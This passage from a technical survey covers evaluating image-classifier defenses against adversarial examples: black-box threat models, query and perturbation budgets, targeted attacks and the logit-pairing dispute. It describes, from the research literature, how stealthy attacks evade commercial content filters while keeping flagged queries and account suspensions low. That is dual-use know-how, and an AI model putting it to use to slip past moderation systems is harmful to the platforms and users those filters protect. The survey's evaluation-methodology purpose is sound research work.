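A top-k attacker can ignore the scores and use any hard-label attack, just as a white-box attacker can ignore the parameters. If the best known top-k attack performs worse than a hard-label attack, researchers have not yet learned to use the extra scores well. A defender whose service returns top scores may overestimate its robustness by testing it only with attacks designed for those scores, so the tests should also include attacks that need less information.

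The scores probably contain useful information that these attacks miss. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeds 20% of the time and full-score attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time. A good top-k attack should have a success rate between the two.

Their other experiment examined a published claim of progress. An attack called ODS-RGF uses several surrogate models to choose promising directions for its queries. The paper that introduced it reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first built adversarial examples on the surrogates and submitted them to the target, then ran the Square Attack on the images for which this had failed. They called the combination Hybrid-Square:

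| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF appeared to cut the number of queries almost in half. When both methods had the same information, the older one needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the reported gain could therefore have come from having surrogates at all, though combining ODS-RGF with the same first step might still improve on 117. An earlier paper had already proposed trying surrogates first. All three attacks would count as black-box in both papers, so readers could not tell from the label that the comparison was unequal.

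### What "black-box robust" can mean

The same ambiguity can make defenses look better than they are. Suppose a defender adds a defense to a network, builds adversarial examples on the undefended version, and finds that they fail on the defended one. The defender can truthfully report that the attacker lacked the defended network's parameters, and call the defense robust to black-box attacks. But the test shows only that the two networks make different mistakes. Das and colleagues used "black-box" this way for SHIELD.

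An attacker who can query the defended network does better to train the surrogate on its outputs. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier adversarially trained with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. They generated adversarial examples using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3. The examples fooled the defended network 10.12% of the time when generated directly on that network, and 38.54% of the time when generated on the surrogate.

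This is a hardness inversion, since the attacker with less access did better. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. Training on small changes had flattened the gradient near each image without removing the adversarial examples slightly farther away. The surrogate reproduced where the target's answers changed but not its flattened gradient. When they trained the target with changes of up to 0.3, the direct attack succeeded on 0.91% of images and the surrogate-based one on 1.31%. This training removed most of the errors that this method could find, rather than just hiding them.

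Mahmood and colleagues reviewed how nine later defenses had been tested and report that four of the original papers, including the one on The Odds are Odd, had no black-box tests. Two others had used only surrogates whose training did not involve the defense. These were the papers on Feature Distillation, which compresses images in a way designed for neural networks, and k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which replaces the network's activation function with a discontinuous one that masks gradients. Only the paper on Buffer Zones (BUZz), in which several networks must agree on a label, had considered an attacker who had the training data and could also query the defense.

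Mahmood and colleagues tested all nine defenses with two kinds of surrogate. The "pure" attacker trains one on the original images and their true labels. The "adaptive" attacker has the defended system label the images, trains the surrogate on those labels, and generates more images using Papernot and colleagues' method. "Adaptive" has a weaker meaning here than in most work on defenses, because the attacker doesn't tailor the procedure to each defense.

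They report most results relative to an undefended network. Converted into accuracy under attack, some of their figures for CIFAR-10 are:

| Attacker's training images | Labels from | Undefended | k-WTA | Feature Distillation | BUZz, eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Original dataset | 38.4% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 89.2% |
| 100% | Target | 25.9% | 13.5% | 39.7% | 92.6% |
| 50% | Target | 42.6% | 18.5% | 41.6% | 94.7% |
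| 25% | Target | 59.7% | 33.9% | 45.1% | 97.1% |
| 1% | Target | 79.3% | 77.5% | 75.7% | 99.3% |

All of these figures come from the same untargeted attack, run on different surrogates. k-WTA's accuracy ranges from 13.5% to 77.5% depending on the attacker, and a paper could report either number as accuracy under a black-box attack. When the attacker had all the images, using the target's labels lowered k-WTA's accuracy by 25 points. The undefended network's accuracy fell by about half as much, so about half of k-WTA's drop probably reflects a better surrogate in general rather than a particular weakness of k-WTA. For Feature Distillation, the source of the labels made almost no difference.

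The attackers' names are not a ranking by strength, since an "adaptive" attacker with 1% of the data did far worse than a "pure" one with all of it. The rows also differ in the number of queries as well as the amount of data. The method doubles the set of images in each round, so an attacker who starts with a hundredth of the data presumably sends about a hundredth as many queries.

The main result is that seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 points over no defense when the attacker had all the training data and could query the target. This held for both CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, though not for the same seven. The 25-point threshold would make little sense for the weakest attacker, because the undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy against that attacker and a defense could add at most 20.7 points.

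BUZz did best by a wide margin, but three of the study's authors had also developed it, and the study took its attack settings from their earlier paper. BUZz can reject an image when its networks disagree, which counts as a success for the defense. It also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 17 points.

The study also left out every attack that refines an image by querying the target. Mahmood and colleagues reasoned that gradient masking can stop score-based attacks and that a little randomness can stop hard-label attacks. But they classify only four of the nine defenses as transforming the input at random, so a hard-label attack would have been a reasonable test of the other five, which include BUZz and k-WTA. Although the study was meant to broaden black-box testing, its results support a claim about only some black-box attackers.

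### What a black-box claim has to state

A defender who claims robustness to black-box attacks should replace the label with a description of the attacker, alongside the perturbation budget and the attacker's goal. The description has to settle:

- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image, and whether any limit on queries applies to each image or to all of them together;
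- whether each answer contains the predicted class, the top k scores or all the scores;
- whether the answers come from the defended system or from an undefended copy;
- how much data the attacker has, and how closely it matches the target's training data;
- which pretrained models the attacker may use, and what data those models learned from;
- whether the attacker knows the architecture and the defense.

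For example, a defender might claim that a classifier keeps 60% accuracy against an untargeted attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker knows the defense and the architecture, has 500 of the 50,000 training images, and may download any public ImageNet model. They can submit 10,000 images in total to the defended system and see only the predicted classes. An evaluator can test this claim with transfer attacks, hard-label attacks, and surrogate models trained on the system's predictions.

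## Limits on perturbation, queries and computing time

A claim like the one above limits how far the attacker may change an image and how many queries they may send, but not their computing time. Defenders have good reasons to include limits on changes and queries in the threat model, but much weaker reasons to limit computing time.

### Fixed budgets and minimum distances

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, divides gradient-based attacks into two families. These correspond to the two measures of robustness in the first section. Fixed-budget attacks estimate the worst-case loss within ε, and minimum-norm attacks estimate the minimum distance.

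Either kind of result can be converted into the other. If d is the smallest change that makes the classifier err on an image, an attacker with budget ε can succeed on that image exactly when d ≤ ε. The success rate is therefore

S(ε) = (number of images with d ≤ ε) / (number of images)

S(ε) is the cumulative distribution function of the minimum distances, the share of those distances that are no larger than ε. Robust accuracy is 1 − S(ε) if images misclassified without an attack are assigned d = 0.

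Suppose that five images have minimum distances of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, in units of 1/255:

| Budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The success rate at ε = 4 is 60%, and the median distance is 3. An evaluator who tests only ε = 4 learns that the attack succeeds on three images, but not whether the classifier would still be correct on the other two at a budget of 5 or 50. The median also doesn't show how the distances are spread. If all five images had a distance of 3, the median would be the same, but an attacker with a budget of 2 would fool the classifier on none of them, compared with two here.

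Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a rising budget, which shows all of this at once. They call the plot a security evaluation curve, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) uses the name "robustness curve". Carlini and colleagues explain how to draw one with little computation. With a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator attacks each image once, sorts the distances and moves a threshold along them. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for every ε, unless the evaluator does a binary search for each image. For the image with a distance of 6, they might try 8 (success), 4 (failure), 6 (success) and 5 (failure), which finds the distance in four runs. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget in a similar way, and a fixed-budget attack called APGD was among the best at finding small changes.

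An attack can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, but *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses, notes that this bound is often far below the true value.

The curve can also reveal a faulty attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy levels off above chance, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. For an attack with no limit on the perturbation, they recommend reporting the distance between the original and altered images, since the success rate should always be 100%.

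### Rankings that change with ε

The curves of two classifiers can cross, and then the choice of ε decides which one looks better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five methods. Converted from error rates, their results for robust accuracy are:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
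|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several distances at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. The difference between 8% and 9% may mean little, but the robust-loss network's lead of 19 points is hard to dismiss. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one budget.

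When defenses are tested at a single ε, a training method can do well by moving the decision boundary just past ε from each image, without making the classifier much more robust to larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in networks trained on images of digits and clothing with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The networks' robustness curves changed slope at about 0.1.

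Newer defenses also change rank as the perturbation budget changes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at ten budgets under the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Seventeen moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. However, they found only one pair whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above the standard budget, so the other ℓ∞ reversals probably happen at smaller budgets, where a model's accuracy on clean images matters more.

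They propose ranking defenses by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing an ε. But the area averages over all budgets, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show whether a defense is strong against small changes or large ones. A defender who expects changes of up to 8/255 still has to state that limit in the threat model. Readers can then use the curve to check whether the defense would keep its lead if the limit were 6/255 or 10/255.

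### Counting queries

Query counts are often averaged over only the images on which an attack succeeded, which can make an attack that fails more often look more efficient. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 90 of 100 images with a mean of 1,000 queries, and attack B does so on 60 images with a mean of 300. B's mean leaves out 40 images, which are probably the hard ones. Stopping A early on hard images could lower its mean too.

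Neither attack is better until the threat model sets a query budget. To see why, suppose A needs 200 queries for 30 of its images and 1,400 for the other 60. B needs 200 queries for 50 images and 800 for the other 10. These numbers give the means above. If each attack keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of queries, the results are:

| Query budget per image | Images solved by A | Images solved by B | Queries per solved image, A | Queries per solved image, B |
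|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 50 | 1,367 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 2,533 | 967 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 60 | 1,222 | 1,633 |

The last two columns include the queries used on images the attack failed to solve. With a budget of 2,000 queries, A solves more images than B and uses fewer queries per solved image, even though its mean over successes is more than three times B's.

A curve of success rate against the number of queries accounts for failed images, because they stay in the denominator. The curve also needs a fixed perturbation budget ε, because many hard-label attacks start with a large perturbation and shrink it query by query, so they need more queries to meet a smaller budget.

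### Queries that raise an alarm

A total also treats all queries as equally costly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that screen out bad content. Someone who uploads ordinary photographs to a social network attracts no attention, but someone whose uploads the filter keeps flagging as pornography may lose the account. They propose the cost

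cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where every query costs c₀ and a flagged one costs c_flagged on top. Since these prices vary between systems, they advise researchers to report both counts. In most of their own experiments they set c₀ to zero and count only the flagged queries.

They ran existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treated the image's original class as the flagged one. These are the median numbers of queries needed to bring the median ℓ2 distance down to 10, with one of their redesigned attacks in the last row:

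| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Stealthy OPT | about 1.7 million | 686 |

The existing attacks rank in the same order in both columns, so counting flagged queries doesn't change their ranking. The count matters for attacks designed to keep it low. OPT uses most of its queries to find the point on the line between the original image and an unflagged one where the classifier's answer changes. If the line has 1,000 steps, a binary search takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. Stealthy OPT instead starts at the unflagged end and moves one step at a time. This can take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. Searching in coarse steps and then in fine ones is a compromise that takes about 63 queries, two of them flagged.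 The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking few eggs.

OPT was the worst of the four existing attacks, but its stealthy version makes fewer flagged queries than any of them. In the table, Stealthy OPT makes 267 fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump but about 1.67 million more queries in total, so it is better overall only if c_flagged is more than about 6,300 times c₀. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 from the posting rules of Facebook and Twitter, so it is unclear which attack is better.

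The case for stealth is stronger under ℓ∞. The RayS attack needed 225 queries against a commercial detector of sexual images, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. RayS is cheaper if every query costs the same fee. But if a platform restricts an account after seven violations, RayS uses up about 25 accounts and the stealthy version about 12.

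Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. They consider an attack that sends a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones, on a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. The flagged queries use up 10 accounts, while the unflagged ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit. A patient attacker could wait until the next day instead, so the number of accounts needed depends partly on how long the attacker will wait. In Salmani and colleagues' own attacks, which weight a flagged query c times as heavily as an unflagged one, each search step divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 : c. This gives a binary search when c = 1 and approaches the step-by-step search as c grows. They report improvements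 of up to 40% over earlier attacks in some settings.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) raises the more basic concern that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. For a system that reacts that quickly, the threat model should cap flagged queries directly, perhaps at ten. None of the attacks in the table comes close to staying within that limit.

### Computing time

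A defender can count and cut off an attacker's queries because they run on the defender's system. In a white-box or transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on their own machines, where the defender can't limit them. Carlini and colleagues therefore see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can take 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues followed the same principle when they tested defenses, running each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

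A defense that forces the attacker to take ten times as many steps may turn a one-second attack into a ten-second one. By comparison, each bit added to a random cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it. A defender may still claim to stop only attackers with little computing power, as Shumailov and colleagues did for *The Taboo Trap*, but the claim has to state that limit. Otherwise, an evaluator should run the attack until more steps stop helping. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on common image datasets generally converge within 1,000 steps, although Carlini and colleagues mention a case that took a million.

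Computing time matters more when researchers compare attacks, because an attacker with a deadline wants the attack that achieves the most in the time available. Researchers usually run each transfer attack for the same number of iterations. Suya and colleagues think this is unfair, since an iteration of one attack can take much longer than an iteration of another. They ran targeted transfer attacks against an image classifier, first for 100 iterations each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. The SMI-FGSM attack did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM over 100 iterations, but MIDI-FGSM did better over 30 minutes because it completed nearly twice as many iterations in that time. When MIDI-FGSM ran for long enough, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than a slower attack, Admix-FGSM, did at the usual 40 iterations.

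Running time is an imperfect measure because it depends on the hardware, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, and also on the code. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of the same attacks from different software libraries and found that one version of APGD scored 91% on their measure of attack quality and another only 26%. The weaker version restarted five times by default and used up its allowance before it could try smaller budgets. A comparison by running time is therefore most useful when it also reports the hardware, the implementation and the number of iterations.

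More computing time does not always help transfer attacks. Suya and colleagues found that success against an adversarially trained network peaked at about ten iterations, while the attack kept improving on the surrogate. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that transfer attacks that use momentum, where each step partly continues the previous ones, also get worse with more iterations. An attacker who can't query the target doesn't know when to stop, so an evaluator who reports the best iteration gives the attacker information they wouldn't have.

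### What benchmarks fix

Recent benchmarks for white-box attacks differ in which budget they hold constant:

| Benchmark | What it ranks | Perturbation budget | Computing budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBench* | Defenses | One ε for each dataset and distance | No set total |
| Cinà and colleagues | Attacks | None, uses the whole curve | 2,000 passes |
| Scionis and colleagues | Defenses | None, uses the whole curve | 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes |

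A pass is one run through the network, either forward to get its output or backward to get the gradient. An ordinary gradient step uses one of each, so 2,000 passes allow about 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues both call these passes "queries", but the count measures computation and is unrelated to any limit on what an attacker may send to someone else's system.

*RobustBench* relies on AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. The standard ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, but the amount of computation varies because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the classifier. In tests by Scionis and colleagues under ℓ∞, it used an average of 192 passes per image on a model with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on a model with 67.8% robust accuracy.

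Their own combination of attacks, with 12,000 passes, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budgets, but by 0.2 points less at the ℓ∞ ones. They also point out that an evaluator can reject a weak defense with fewer passes. Extra passes can only lower a defense's measured curve, so if the curve after 4,000 passes is already below another defense's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 cannot change which is higher. A high curve after 4,000 passes is inconclusive, and even 12,000 may not be enough for a defense that masks gradients, because every attack in their collection follows the gradient.

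## Which error the attacker wants, and with what confidence

Robust accuracy counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Some attackers need a particular wrong answer, or need the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer. Either requirement makes the attack harder, so a defense looks stronger when evaluators test it only against these attackers.

### Four goals

Let y be the true label of the clean image x, and let x′ be the altered image. Each goal is a condition on f(x′), the class that the classifier predicts. The last column applies the conditions to the altered cat image from the first section, which has logits of 3.2 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck:

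| Goal | Condition for success | Altered cat image |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | f(x′) ≠ y | Succeeds |
| Targeted at class t | f(x′) = t, where t ≠ y | Succeeds for dog, fails for truck |
| Source-to-target, from s to t | y = s and f(x′) = t | Succeeds for cat to dog |
| Least-likely class | f(x′) = the class i with the lowest pᵢ(x) | Fails, because that class is truck |

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives class i for the clean image. The attack fails for truck because the attacker followed the gradient toward dog. An attacker who aimed for truck would have produced a different x′, which might have succeeded.

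A source-to-target goal also specifies the input's true class, as when a malicious program has to pass as benign. Untargeted and targeted attacks differ only when there are at least three classes, because a two-class detector has only one wrong answer for a malicious file.

Biggio and Roli call an attack error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. They use "targeted" for attacks on chosen inputs. If an attacker needs a classifier to misclassify one particular photograph of a stop sign but doesn't care which wrong class it outputs, Biggio and Roli would call the attack targeted and error-generic, while most papers on image classifiers would call it untargeted.

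### How to choose the target class

A targeted test needs a rule for choosing t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used three:

- In the average case, the target is a random wrong class.
- In the best case, the evaluator attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest.
- In the worst case, the evaluator attacks every wrong class and reports the hardest.

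"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. The rule has a large effect on the measured distance. These are the mean ℓ2 distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on undefended networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Classes | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
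| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner labeled the best and worst cases "untargeted" and "least likely" and approximated both by trying 100 random classes instead of all 999 wrong ones. The gap is even wider when distance is the number of pixels changed, which averaged 48 in the best case and 5,200 in the worst. Reporting only the worst case would make an undefended network look many times more robust than reporting only the best.

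### Why targeted tests flatter a defense

An untargeted attack is always at least as easy as a targeted one. To prove this, take an image x and an optimal attacker, who finds a successful x′ whenever the threat model permits one. Let U = 1 if some permitted x′ makes the classifier wrong, and U = 0 otherwise. For each wrong class t, let Tₜ = 1 if some permitted x′ makes the classifier predict t, and Tₜ = 0 otherwise. The classifier always predicts exactly one class, so f(x′) ≠ y means that f(x′) is one of the wrong classes. Therefore

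U = max Tₜ, with the maximum over all t ≠ y

An untargeted attacker can thus defeat exactly the images that a targeted attacker can defeat for at least one wrong class. Since Tₜ ≤ U for every image and every t, no rule for choosing the target can give a higher success rate than the untargeted attack. By the same argument, the smallest change that causes any error is the smallest of the changes needed to produce each wrong class. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, though often less accurate, way of targeting every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

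The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates can be very large. Suppose there are ten classes, and an attacker can push each image into exactly one of the nine wrong ones. An untargeted attack succeeds on every image, but an attack with a random target succeeds on only about 11%. With 1,000 classes, the random-target attack would succeed on about 0.1% of images. The defense would seem almost perfect in that test, although an attacker could make it misclassify every image.

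A low rate of hitting the target can hide many errors, because a targeted attack that misses its target may still cause a different error. For example, in the white-box test of SHIELD, the attack hit its target on 643 of 1,000 images, but SHIELD misclassified 983. An evaluator who runs targeted attacks should therefore report accuracy as well as target hits. That accuracy is still only an upper bound on accuracy against an untargeted attacker, who would look for the easiest error to cause.

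### Near-synonyms on ImageNet

Researchers usually run targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are almost the same. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found untargeted attacks sufficient for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are very different from one another. On ImageNet, such attacks may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they considered uninteresting. They therefore introduced the least-likely-class attack, which targets the class the network ranks lowest. For a good classifier, that class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes an error such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

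The attack starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats the step

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ, t)))

Here t is the least likely class for the clean image, J is the negative log probability of t, and α is the step size. Each step lowers J, which makes t more probable. If any pixel is then outside the budget, the clip function moves it back inside.

This goal works well for demonstrating an attack, because making a network classify a dog as an airplane also shows that the attacker can cause an error. It is a poor choice for demonstrating a defense, since a network that never calls a dog an airplane may still make the serious mistake of calling it a cat.

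An evaluator who wants to ignore confusion between similar breeds can define S(y) as the true class together with its near-synonyms, and count the attack as successful only if f(x′) is outside S(y). The attacker may then choose any of the remaining classes, so the test includes every serious error instead of only one. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, is a cruder way to ignore such confusion.

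A least-likely-class attack can also expose a badly performing untargeted one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports the accuracy of an ImageNet network that had trained on one-step adversarial examples:

| Iterative attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Least-likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

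At a budget of 16/255, the targeted attack left the network with far lower accuracy than the untargeted attack, even though its goal is harder. This hardness inversion does not contradict the proof, which assumes an optimal attacker, but it means that the untargeted attack was far from optimal. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to use both attacks and to state which one produced each result. An evaluator can then count the network as failing on an image if either attack causes an error.

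### The dispute over adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, three researchers at Google Brain reported a large improvement in robustness on ImageNet, where strong white-box attacks had caused error rates of about 99% in earlier defenses. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network adversarially and also penalized it for giving an image and its adversarial version different logits. The network minimizes

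J + λ · (average of L(Z(x), Z(x̃)))

where J is the usual loss for adversarial training, x̃ is the adversarial version of x, Z gives the logits, L measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Their white-box attacker knew everything about the network and could change each pixel by up to 16/255. For ImageNet, they used only targeted attacks, aimed at either a random class or the least likely one. They cited Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's advice that accuracy under targeted attacks is more meaningful on ImageNet, because untargeted attacks may only make the network confuse similar dog breeds. Their attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each.

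Kannan and colleagues reported that the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 27.9% with logit pairing, 3.9% with their version of adversarial training alone, and 0.7% for an undefended network. They called logit pairing the state of the art, but warned that someone might develop attacks against it.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept to the stated threat model, with a white-box attacker, random targets and a budget of 16/255. The released code ran attacks for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. Their own version of the attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images.

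Ten steps were probably too few. A pixel that moves 2/255 at a time can travel at most 20/255 in ten steps, but the permitted range is 32/255 wide. An attack that starts from a random point in the range may therefore run out of steps even if every step goes in the right direction. Engstrom and colleagues also found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier near an image. Attacks still succeeded but needed more steps.

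Engstrom and colleagues also criticized the choice of goal, since robustness to targeted attacks alone is a weaker claim than robustness to untargeted ones. Kannan and colleagues had cited advice co-written by Athalye, who was also one of Engstrom's coauthors. Engstrom and colleagues said that this advice was about evaluating attacks and did not extend to showing that a defense was secure. In this case, however, the goal hardly affected the result, as an untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% and the targeted one reduced it to 0.6%. The original test had overestimated the released network's robustness mainly because its targeted attacks were too weak.

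Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The headline figure of 27.9% was for an Inception v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues had broken the released model, a residual network. Outsiders couldn't test the unreleased model, and training a similar one had taken about six days on 53 graphics processors. The guide by Carlini and colleagues, which Athalye, Goodfellow and Kurakin helped write the next year, advises researchers to release the same model that they evaluated.

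Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, thought that this single test was too narrow. The released network had trained on clean examples with the pairing penalty added, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with ordinary adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, again with a white-box attacker, random targets and a budget of 16/255. Their stronger attack took 400 larger steps and restarted from 100 random points, keeping the most harmful result:

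| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10 steps | Accuracy, 400 steps and 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released network with logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Trained on half adversarial examples | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Trained on adversarial examples only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

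The released network was the most robust of the five under the weak attack and the least robust under the strong one. Logit pairing raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points in the network trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. In the network trained on adversarial examples alone, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether even these gains were real or whether logit pairing had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

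They also confirmed Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that training against untargeted attacks gives higher robust accuracy than training against targeted attacks, which Kannan and colleagues had used. Untargeted attacks raise the loss for the true class, while targeted attacks lower the loss for a chosen wrong class.

### How far the wrong class must lead

An attacker may also want the wrong class to win by a clear margin. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack has a setting for this, the confidence margin κ. It searches for the x′ that minimizes

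‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ), with the inner maximum over all i ≠ t

The first term is the squared distance from the clean image. In the second, Zᵢ is the logit of class i and t is the target, so the difference is positive until the target leads, then negative. The outer maximum stops this term from falling below −κ, so once the target leads by κ, a wider lead no longer lowers the objective and only a smaller change to the image does. The constant c balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

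For the altered cat image with dog as the target, the difference is 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4. The attack succeeds with κ = 0 but fails with κ = 2, because dog leads by only 0.4 and needs another 1.6. With truck as the target, the difference is 3.6 − 0.1 = 3.5, so the image fails for every κ. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on attacking several networks at once, gives the untargeted version:

max( Z_y(x′) − max Zᵢ(x′), −κ ), with the inner maximum over all i ≠ y

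In an untargeted attack, any wrong class may lead, but it still has to beat the true class by at least κ. The cat image again gives −0.4, so the attack succeeds with κ = 0 and fails with κ = 2.

A margin in logits corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, because pₜ/pᵢ = exp(Zₜ − Zᵢ). A margin of 0.4 makes dog about 1.5 times as probable as cat, and a margin of 2 would make it about 7.4 times as probable.

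The same κ can be easy to reach on one network and hard on another. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, has a similar effect. It trains a network on another network's probabilities, dividing the logits by a constant during training but not afterward. With a constant of 100, the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. κ is therefore informative only if the evaluator also names the network.

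### What a larger margin costs and gains

Raising κ usually requires a larger perturbation. In the cat example, the dog logit minus the cat logit starts at −1.0. If this difference rises at a constant rate as the image changes, reaching +2 requires a change three times as large as reaching 0. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to ordinary errors within a given budget but not to errors with κ = 2.

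In return, a higher κ makes the example less fragile. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may undo an attack made with κ = 0. Even saving the image can undo it, because the attack computes fractional pixel values and an image file stores whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner rounded the pixel values and, where necessary, adjusted individual pixels to restore the attack.

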